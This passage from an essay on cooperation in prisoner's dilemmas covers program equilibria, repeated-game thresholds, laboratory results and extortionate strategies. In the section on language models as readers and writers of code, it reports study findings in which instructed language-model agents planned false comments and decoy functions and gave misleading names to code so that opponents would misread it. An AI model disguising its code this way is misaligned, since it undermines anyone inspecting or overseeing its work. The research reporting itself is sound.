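If she always cooperates, x is 1 and she gets 3. The slope of the expression at that point is 1 − 3ε. If the slope is negative, she can gain by cooperating slightly less often, so ε must be at most 1/3 in Game A to prevent this. With ε = 0.4, she could get about 3.02 by cooperating five-sixths of the time.

In Game B, ε can be as high as 1/2. Occasional defection is less attractive because a player who mixes cooperation and defection will sometimes cooperate while her partner defects, and she then loses 4 instead of 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a game with T = 4 and the other payoffs as in Game A.

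There is a trade-off in choosing ε. Unlike FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector, and a lower ε makes this less common. But a lower ε also means more runs when two such programs meet:

| ε | Expected loss to a defector, Game A | Expected loss to a defector, Game B | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 100 |

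Oesterheld also showed that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that ε-grounded Fair Bot either cooperates outright or copies whatever FairBot does. So if FairBot cooperates, ε-grounded Fair Bot does too, and Löb's theorem applies much as it does to two FairBots.

ε-grounded Fair Bot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot can't prove that it always defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot has to be changed slightly, to accept a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with a high enough probability. If PrudentBot requires 95% and ε is 0.1, it will defect against ε-grounded Fair Bot, which defects against DefectBot only 90% of the time. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

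Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if each program runs two others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε more runs. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of runs can grow without end. They solve this by having all the programs share the same random numbers, which determine in advance how many layers of simulation there will be.

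### Good and bad equilibria

Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a general result about which payoffs programs can support in equilibrium. Such results are called folk theorems because the earliest, about repeated games, was common knowledge among game theorists before anyone published it. Tennenholtz showed that an outcome players could produce by choosing independently, including at random, can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least as much as they could secure against opponents trying to minimize that player's payoff.

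In Games A and B, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies, as do much less equal outcomes. Suppose Row's program always cooperates with Column's, and Column's cooperates with Row's 40% of the time. Both defect against any other program. In Game A, Row gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and Column gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Row would get at most 1 if he submitted a different program, so he has no reason to change. In Game B, Column's program would have to cooperate at least two-thirds of the time for Row to get at least 1.

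Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if Column submits DefectBot, Row can't get more than 1 with any program. Access to code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, which was also true of mediators.

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a folk theorem for conditional commitment devices more generally. Such a device commits a player to an action that depends on the devices the other players have chosen. A program is one example, and a contract that refers to the other party's contract could be another. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends this work to players with private information. It notes that devices that respond to the identity of other devices have the same weakness as CliqueBot, since they can't cooperate with a different device that would behave the same way.

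Cooper and colleagues found that programs that rely on simulation can support any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than they could secure alone, provided the programs share random numbers. Without shared random numbers, they cannot support some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Researchers often describe FairBot and its relatives as more "robust" than CliqueBot, but Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has formally defined the term. An extra space in its partner's code clearly shouldn't affect what a program does, but it is much less clear how the program should treat a partner that cooperates 95% of the time.

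### Checking the code that runs

All of this assumes that the code a player shows is the code that will run. If Column shows Row a FairBot but secretly runs DefectBot, Row cooperates and Column gets 5. Gauthier's constrained maximizers had the same problem with people who faked their dispositions.

FairBot protects Row from exploitation only if the code Column shows him is the code she runs. Suppose he thinks the FairBot she shows him is real with probability v, and that otherwise she will defect. If he submits FairBot, his expected payoff is 3v in Game A and 3v − 3(1 − v) in Game B. If he submits DefectBot, he gets 1. He should therefore submit FairBot in Game A if v is above 1/3, but in Game B only if v is above 2/3.

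A trusted third party could run both programs, or the players could use a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a shared public network. Oesterheld's example is a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. Donors or partner charities would still need a way to check that the charity follows the published code. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge that even artificial agents would rarely have access to each other's source code. They treat such access as a limiting case of the partial information that agents normally have.

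Even genuine code may be too hard to analyse. LaVictoire and colleagues describe the idealised versions of FairBot and PrudentBot, which have unlimited searches, as computationally intractable. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids this problem because an agent can run a program without understanding it, but running a large system ten or a hundred times for a single decision could take a lot of computation.

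Transparency can also make a player vulnerable to threats. Suppose Row has to show his program first, and the program accepts any deal that gives him more than 1. Column can run it and find out that he would accept the unequal deal that gives him 1.2 and her 4.2. Without this information, she would worry that he might refuse and leave her with 1.

FairBot is a good defence here. It defects against a program that cooperates only 40% of the time, because it can't prove that the program cooperates. Column can see this too, and does best by cooperating. Transparency is more dangerous when Column can threaten harm outside the payoff table, because she can test which threats would work without carrying any out.

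### Language models as readers and writers of code

Until recently, most work on these games was theoretical, and people wrote the programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models could read and write such programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string.

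Asking models to reason step by step made their predictions much more accurate. On the original code, it raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40% to 80%. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But the test is easier than the problem FairBot faces, because a strategy that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still defect against the program reading it. The strategies also came from a public library, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The results on disguised code suggest, though, that the models weren't relying only on familiar names.

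Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The matches used Game A's payoffs but lasted ten rounds each. After a match, each side saw the other's code and could rewrite its own before the next one. Each pairing played ten matches in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to mislead their opponents where that would help.

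All three types generally did best with a cooperative partner. The other two types exploited cooperative agents somewhat, but the losses were moderate, and deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

Repetition could have sustained much of this cooperation without any access to code, so the result is not evidence that reading code led to cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves. The agents were still reacting to the code they had seen between matches, and another model classified only 9.9% of their later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one.

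Visible code can still mislead. In another game, where two agents collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple rule for chasing the nearest coin. The plan included a false comment and a decoy function that would never affect the outcome. The finished program had neither, but it gave bland names to the functions that made the prediction. Such tricks might fool a language model that skims the code, but they wouldn't affect a proof or a simulation.

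To estimate which types of agent would survive, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated how a mixed population would change if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

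Another of their experiments comes closer to fixing CliqueBot's main weakness. They asked two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without coordinating on the text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 moves.

So the programs could cooperate without being identical. But the instructions encouraged them to consider cooperating at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which could produce the same pattern without any comparison of code. The experiment also didn't test them against programs written to look similar and then defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study by Adrian Hutter, from 2020, in which agents instead learned by trial and error and failed to settle on cooperation, even with access to each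 other's strategies.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave o4-mini the opponent's code and asked it to write the best response. They then used errors and game results to improve the program over several attempts. The two sides took turns doing this. The language model read the opponent's code while writing, but the finished program didn't need to read it.

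In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the programs occasionally came close to the best outcome but performed inconsistently.

None of these games gave a player any reason to exploit the other, so we can't tell from the results whether the method would sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. There is some reason to doubt that it would. If Column submits FairBot, one of Row's best responses is CooperateBot. But if Row submits CooperateBot, Column's best response is to defect, and Row's best response to that is to defect too. Lin and colleagues justify the open exchange of code mainly for fully cooperative settings, where nobody has an incentive to deceive.

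## Working out whether repeated play can sustain cooperation

Two players who expect to meet again can punish each other by ceasing to cooperate. A fishmonger who cheats a regular customer loses that customer, without any need for a court, deposit or inspection of code. Whether that loss outweighs the temptation to cheat depends mainly on how likely the two are to deal with each other again.

Suppose that after every round of Game A or Game B, the same two players play another with probability δ, the *continuation probability*. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.75 and 10 when it is 0.9. A player also weights the next round's payoff by δ, because that payoff may never arrive. Impatience lowers the weight further. If there is a 90% chance of another round and a player values next round's payoff at 90% of today's, his δ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

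### The grim-trigger condition

*Grim trigger* is the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. If Column follows it and Row cooperates in every round, Row expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If Row defects straight away, he gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

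δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Row gains nothing by waiting to defect, because he faces the same comparison in every round. The threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 in both Game A and Game B, or g/(1 + g) on the common scale.

Future rounds work much like a bond, because a player who defects gives up R − P in each of them. His total loss, which is his exposure to retaliation, is 2δ/(1 − δ) in either game. This is 2 when δ is 0.5, 6 when δ is 0.75 and 18 when δ is 0.9, while the temptation is 2 in every case.

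S doesn't appear in the condition because each player in this equilibrium is certain that the other will cooperate in the first round. Neither expects to be the victim of a defection, so it doesn't matter how bad that would be. Cooperation therefore looks as easy to sustain in Game B as in Game A.

The threat in grim trigger is credible, because once both players expect permanent defection, each does best by defecting. But it is harsher than necessary. If the players instead respond to any defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again, a defector loses 2δ + 2δ², which offsets the gain of 2 from defecting if δ is at least about 0.62. With a three-round punishment, δ need only be about 0.54. A single round of mutual defection is never enough in these two games, because the defector loses only 2δ, which is less than 2.

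### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports steady cooperation, but similar threats can support many other patterns of play. Under the folk theorem for repeated games, players can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the other did. The theorem assumes that the players are patient enough, there is no known last round, and each sees what the other did.

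Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome, as it was for programs, and so can the unequal split in Game A that gives Row 1.2 and Column 4.2. In that split, Row always cooperates while Column defects in three rounds out of five. Row accepts this because if Row ever defected, permanent defection would follow. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is.

So a high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The economist Jean Tirole called the abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Many economists deal with it by assuming players will settle on the best equilibrium available to them. This assumption is convenient, but the experiments show that it is often wrong.

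### Cooperating with a partner one isn't sure of

In practice, Row may know that cooperation is an equilibrium without knowing whether Column will cooperate. Suppose he thinks she will either play grim trigger or always defect, and he is choosing between the same two strategies. With δ = 0.7, these are his expected totals:

| Row's strategy | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects | Average |
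|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger, Game A** | 10 | 2.33 | 6.17 |
| **Grim trigger, Game B** | 10 | −0.67 | 4.67 |
| **Always defect, either game** | 7.33 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

If Row thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, he should cooperate in Game A and defect in Game B, although δ is well above 1/2 in both. He risks being exploited only once, since he stops cooperating after the first round, but he loses 4 in that round in Game B, compared with 1 in Game A.

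To find the value of δ at which he would switch, set the two averages equal. The terms for later mutual defection partly cancel, which leaves R − P = (1 − δ)(T − S). Cooperating is the better choice when

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

The threshold is 3/5 = 0.60 in Game A and 6/8 = 0.75 in Game B. Both kinds of loss from the payoff table now affect the threshold, because its numerator is the temptation plus the exposure to exploitation.

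Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived this stricter threshold from axioms about how players should select among equilibria. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, reached the same value by measuring how risky a cooperative equilibrium is compared with always defecting, which is completely safe. Game theorists call a strategy *risk dominant* if it is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either of two strategies, so this value is called the *risk-dominance threshold*. It is the same for tit for tat as for grim trigger, because both respond to constant defection in the same way.

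There is nothing special about even odds. The same calculation gives the smallest probability of meeting a cooperative partner at which it pays to cooperate:

| δ | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 20% |

At δ = 0.9, trying to cooperate is worthwhile in Game A with almost any partner, and in Game B if the player thinks there is even a modest chance that the partner will cooperate. Near the equilibrium threshold, a player of either game would need to be almost certain that the partner will cooperate. Talking beforehand might change these beliefs, and *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different critical value of δ for players who can communicate first.

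### Cooperation on either side of the thresholds

Experimenters can create a game with an uncertain end by using a computer to determine at random, after each round, whether play continues. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. They found that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. But their subjects played just one repeated game per condition, so they had little chance to learn.

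Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people much more practice. They recruited 266 undergraduates at New York University, each of whom played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a randomly chosen partner for each game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. Each session used one combination throughout. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round of a game:

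| δ | R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57% | 85% |

In their first game, people hardly responded to δ. As they gained experience, cooperation rates diverged between conditions. Where cooperation wasn't an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in games that began within a subject's first ten rounds of play to about 6% in games that began after 110 rounds. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was both, it rose from 47% to 71%.

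Even passing the stricter threshold didn't guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, people cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Only the most favourable condition, with R = 48 and δ = 0.75, produced high cooperation in every session.

The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which pooled 15 papers, shows much the same pattern across 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Again, these are shares who cooperated in the first round:

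| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below the equilibrium threshold** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Above the equilibrium threshold** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Below the risk-dominance threshold** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Above the risk-dominance threshold** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The risk-dominance threshold separates the groups somewhat better, and one condition gives a stronger reason to prefer it. That condition had δ = 0.75, g = 1 and l = 8 (Game B with S lowered to −15). The equilibrium threshold is still 1/2, so by that standard cooperation should be easy. But the risk-dominance threshold is 0.9, above δ, and no more than one subject in twenty cooperated in the opening round of the seventh game.

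How far δ lies above the threshold also matters. Cooperation was risk dominant in two games with δ = 0.875, but 86% cooperated when g and l were both 1/3, and only about a third did when g was 0.5 and l was 3.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that distance from the equilibrium threshold is the worst predictor they consider, because it leaves out l. They can't tell whether distance from the risk-dominance threshold predicts better than the minimum probability of a cooperative partner, because the two measures are closely correlated in the available data. Papers that one or both of them co-wrote supplied 73% of the subjects, but they report that the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

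Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, isolate the effect of S. Participants played in groups of two to nine and could change their move at any moment during games that lasted a minute on average. One payoff table had g = 1 and l = 1. Another had g = 1 and l = 2, which makes it Game B in different units. The equilibrium threshold was 1/2 in both, but average cooperation was about 9 percentage points lower in the second.

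Cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, even though the equilibrium threshold was the same for every group size. Uncertainty about partners explains this well, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who defects.

Their other result casts some doubt on the idea of building trust gradually. When players could use a slider to choose any level between full defection and full cooperation, cooperation was far lower than when they had to choose one or the other, and it didn't gradually rise. Small steps worked better with the punishable vulnerability that Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues studied, perhaps because each step also gave the partner more power to punish.

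Chance differences in subjects' experience also affect cooperation. In the pooled data, a subject whose previous partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Chance alone determined how long each game lasted, yet a previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 added about 6 points. A group that starts near the minimum belief needed for cooperation may therefore end up cooperative or uncooperative largely by luck.

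### Which strategies people use

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit for tat famous with two computer tournaments, which he reported in 1980. For the first, 14 game theorists submitted strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. The second had 62 entries and a continuation probability of 0.99654, which gives about 289 rounds on average. The payoffs were those of Game A. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both.

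It won without ever outscoring its partner in a match, since it defects only after the partner has. Its total was high because it cooperated with anyone willing to cooperate and left others little to gain by defecting. But a tournament result depends on who enters. Axelrod found that a more forgiving rule, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered that rule in the second, where it did much worse because some new entries exploited its tolerance of single defections.

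Tit for tat also has a weakness in Game A that grim trigger doesn't. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it gets 5, 0, 5, 0, ..., which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. In Game B the same alternation yields 5, −3, 5, −3, ..., and a δ of 1/3 is enough to deter it. Permanent defection is harder to deter, so the threshold for tit for tat in Game B remains 1/2. This is one of the few cases where greater exposure to exploitation helps, because a defector has to let himself be exploited to restore cooperation.

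People don't necessarily choose the strategies that win tournaments. Researchers have estimated people's strategies from their moves, allowing for occasional mistakes, and also asked subjects to write out their plans. With both methods, always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat account for most behaviour. Hardly anyone always cooperates. In the 2011 experiment with δ = 0.75, the estimated share who always defected fell from 66% when R was 32 to 11% when it was 40 and zero when it was 48.

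This matters because people might cooperate more at a high δ without punishing anyone, in which case the theory would predict their behavior correctly but explain it wrongly. The estimates suggest that many do punish. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, proposes instead that players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and otherwise choose at random. He shows that an equilibrium of this kind also exists when the risk-dominance threshold is met, so the threshold's success doesn't reveal which strategies people follow. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, after the first four games, five simple, non-random strategies exactly match 84% of play in games that last more than one round.

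### A known last round

If both players know which round is last, cooperation unravels from that round back to the first, by the argument that Nash accepted for the RAND experiment. The argument holds for any number of rounds and any value of δ.

In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that slight doubt about how the other player will behave can overturn this conclusion. If Row thinks there is a small chance that Column will play tit for tat regardless of her interests, he has a reason to cooperate while many rounds remain. A self-interested Column then has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player so that Row keeps cooperating.

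The arithmetic is simpler if the committed player uses grim trigger. Say Row gives this a 10% chance, and n rounds of Game A are left. If he defects now, both will defect from then on, so he gets at most 5 + (n − 1). Suppose instead that he cooperates until Column defects. If she is committed, he gets 3n. If she is self-interested, the worst she can do is defect immediately, which leaves him with 0 + (n − 1). He therefore expects at least

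0.1 × 3n + 0.9 × (n − 1) = 1.2n − 0.9

This exceeds n + 4 when n is 25 or more, so Row won't defect first while at least 25 rounds remain. In Game B, the immediate loss is larger and the threshold is 39 rounds. Column can work this out too. If she defects early, she gives herself away and gets 1 in every later round, so she does better to cooperate until Row might be about to defect. In a hundred-round game, both cooperate for at least the first 75 rounds of Game A and the first 61 of Game B. In a thousand-round game, cooperation would still break down only in the last few dozen rounds.

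People do cooperate in games with a known end, but less than in games without one. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with a random end to fixed-length games of the same expected length, and found more cooperation when the end was random.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experience teaches people to defect. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one. Average cooperation fell with experience in the shortest games and rose in games of more than eight rounds, which appears to support both sides.

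They found that a single process explains both patterns. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learn to cooperate conditionally up to a certain round and then defect, which removes many early defections and raises average cooperation. Once most people play like this, the first defection moves to earlier rounds from game to game, as backward induction would predict, but the change is slow. In simulations based on the subjects' estimated learning, some cooperation survived for a very long time when the payoffs were favourable.

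A longer game makes cooperation more valuable. When Embrey and colleagues changed the number of rounds but adjusted the payoffs to hold that value constant, about as many people cooperated in the first round of the longer game as in the shorter one. This is evidence against the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason backwards through so many rounds. It doesn't establish that people reason as Kreps and his co-authors supposed, since kindness, or a willingness to settle for nearly the best payoff, could also sustain cooperation for a time.

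Players should avoid a fixed end if possible. If they need one, as with a two-year contract, they should expect defection to be more likely near the end and rely on a bond for that period.

### Mistakes and misread moves

All these calculations assume that players do what they intend and that their partners see it. Suppose instead that in each round each player has a 1% chance of making the move he didn't intend. Two players who use grim trigger will then cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake. After that they will defect forever, apart from further mistakes.

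Tit for tat recovers poorly from slips. If Row slips once, Column defects in the next round while Row copies her earlier cooperation. Row then defects in response, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 per round in Game A. In Game B each averages 1, no better than if they had never cooperated. A second slip during this alternation is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a very long game, the players spend only a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, however rare the slips are, and average 2.25 per round in Game A and 1.5 in Game B.

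Retaliating isn't even in the victim's interest. If Column ignored Row's slip, both would go back to cooperating, whereas retaliation starts the alternation. Any δ high enough to make that alternation unattractive to a would-be defector also makes it unattractive to the victim. Tit for tat's threat is therefore less credible than grim trigger's.

To deal with slips, *generous tit for tat* cooperates with probability q after a defection, and always cooperates after cooperation. If q is too high, its partner gains by defecting. In Game A, a player who defects once gains 2 and, with probability 1 − q, loses 3 in the next round, so when δ is close to 1, q can't exceed 1/3. In Game B, the retaliation loses the player 6, but permanent defection yields an average of 1 + 4q, so q can't exceed 1/2. Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot has the same limits, because it also copies its partner except when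 it occasionally cooperates regardless. With q at its limit, a slip leads to an average of two retaliatory defections in Game A and one in Game B before cooperation resumes.

Under another forgiving rule, *win-stay, lose-shift*, a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a slip, both players defect once and then cooperate again. Recovery is very quick, but this one-round punishment is too mild to sustain cooperation in Game A or Game B at any δ below 1. Few people seem to use the rule, even in games where it could work.

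Missed defections cause the opposite problem. Suppose a player using grim trigger notices each defection with probability m and never sees one that didn't happen. The partner then expects to lose proportionally less by defecting, so the threshold in both games rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + m). If players notice only half of all defections, δ must be at least 2/3. Masaki Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation increased when players received better information about each other's moves.

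People seem to become more forgiving when moves can go wrong. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), a player's move sometimes came out as the opposite of the one intended. In their least tempting game without errors, an estimated 24% of subjects used unconditional cooperation, a strategy that is rare elsewhere. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) notes that many subjects in the noisy games used strategies from the tit-for-tat family, although these weren't equilibria, and that the original analysis found no support for the risk dominance of tit for tat as an explanation of cooperation. The evidence for the stricter threshold is therefore much stronger where players can see each other's moves clearly.

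If two partners take turns defecting and each sincerely claims that the other started it, they are probably caught in this kind of feud. It helps to agree in advance on how to report a mistake and when to resume cooperating, whereas a longer punishment only makes the next mistake more harmful.

### Extortionate strategies

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of strategies that can force an unequal division of the gains from cooperation. These strategies belong to a wider class called *zero-determinant strategies*. A player using one fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does.

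Here is one for Game A. Row looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the second column. The third column shows that probability minus his move in the previous round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. "Gain" means a player's payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

| Previous round | Chance that Row cooperates | Change | Row's gain minus three times Column's |
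|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| **Only Row cooperated** | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| **Only Column cooperated** | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is always 1/26 of the figure in the last column. Over a very long game, the changes must average zero, because Row's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so Row's average gain is three times Column's.

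If Column always cooperates, Row averages 3.73 and Column averages 1.91. If she always defects, both get 1. A partner who looks only for her highest payoff will therefore end up cooperating in every round, while Row takes three-quarters of the gains. Game B also has strategies like this.

Column does not have to adapt. If she plays tit for tat, the two players' average payoffs will be equal. Row's strategy also keeps his gain at three times hers, so both gains must be zero and each player gets 1. Column then gets 0.91 less per round than she would by giving in, but Row gets 2.73 less. This gives him a good reason to change his strategy if he can, and whether Column should hold out depends on how likely he is to do so.

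Extortion also does badly in a population where others can copy it. When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's gain, so both end up with 1. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that extortion strategies are evolutionarily unstable for this sort of reason. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that related generous strategies, which give the player a smaller share of the gains than the partner, do much better in large populations.

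In a 2014 experiment, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against extortionate and generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, but the generous ones earned more on average, because people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner even when refusing lowered their own earnings. A partner may be using extortion if they occasionally defect after mutual cooperation, are never the first to cooperate after mutual defection, and always stay ahead. Honest mistakes should leave neither player consistently ahead.

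### Costly punishment

Players can also punish by harming the partner directly instead of withholding cooperation. Suppose that, after a round of Game A, a player could give up 1 unit to make the other lose 4. That loss would more than offset the temptation of 2. But each punishment destroys 5 units, while a round of mutual cooperation creates only 4 more than a round of mutual defection. Each punishment must therefore replace at least 1.25 rounds of mutual defection with mutual cooperation for the pair to break even, and more if the punished player retaliates.

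Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak tested a punishment option with this ratio of cost to harm in 2008, using repeated games with δ = 0.75. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, because the punishments used up the gains. The highest earners tended not to punish. They answered defection with defection, which protected them from further exploitation at no extra cost.

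## Using reputation when partners change

Answering defection with defection deters cheating only if the two players meet again, which may take a long time in a large community. Suppose 100 people play Game A or Game B in random pairs, with new pairs each round. If Row cheats Column, he will meet her again only once in every 99 rounds on average, so he loses little from her retaliation. Grim trigger deters him only if δ is at least 0.99, compared with 0.5 when the same two people meet every round. In a community of 1,000, δ must be at least 0.999.

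At lower values of δ, cooperation can survive only if people whom Row hasn't harmed respond to what he did to Column. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*, and economists call it *community enforcement*. It usually depends on reputation, which is what a player's current partner knows about how that player has treated others.

### When players know nothing about a new partner

In theory, a community can sustain cooperation even if nobody has a reputation. In the early 1990s, the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison studied a rule under which each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* how this *contagion* deters cheating. If Row defects against Column, Column defects against her next partner, who defects against the next, and so on until most of Row's partners are defecting.

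The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection reaches much of a community of 1,000 in about ten rounds, and much of a community of a million in about twenty. A sufficiently patient player won't start this process. But a player who has just met a defector might prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread. Ellison dealt with this by making the punishment milder, for example by using a public random signal to restart cooperation from time to time.

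The scheme collapses if a few people always defect. In a community of 1,000 where one person in 200 always defects, about five people start the contagion in the first round. Everyone can work this out, so even a player who has met only cooperators expects defection to reach them soon and gains little by continuing to cooperate.

Wolitzky describes a more general result that he proved with Takuo Sugaya. If each player has some fixed chance of being an unconditional defector, however small, every equilibrium in a large enough community gives an average payoff close to that of mutual defection. Greater patience doesn't help. This is because a self-interested player can always imitate the unconditional defectors, and one more defector hardly changes how a large community behaves.

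Laboratory evidence doesn't support contagion either. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people's behaviour didn't match contagion. Cooperation among many strangers therefore seems to require some information about each partner.

### Knowing what a partner has done

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple way to use such information, which they called *image scoring*. A player's image improves when he helps someone and worsens when he refuses, and players help only those with a good image.

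Most work on the subject uses a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the *donation game*, in which each player can give up c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so g and l are both c/(b − c).

Suppose everyone helps unless they know that their partner has a bad record, and that a partner knows a player's record with probability q. Someone who always helps gets b − c in each round. Someone who never helps gets b from partners who don't know his record and nothing from the rest, an average of (1 − q)b. Helping is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, or

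q > c/b

If a favour costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, more than a quarter of partners must know a player's record for cooperation to last. The same comparison in any prisoner's dilemma gives q > (T − R)/(T − P), and this threshold is one-half in both Game A and Game B. It is also the lowest δ at which grim trigger works with a fixed partner. Whether partners change or stay fixed, a cheat must be likely enough to face someone who knows what he did.

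But the calculation assumes that people will punish those with bad records, and image scoring gives them no reason to. Suppose Row meets Column and knows that she never helps anyone. If he refuses to help her, he saves c. But refusing also damages his own record, so his next partner will refuse to help him with probability q, for an expected loss of qb.

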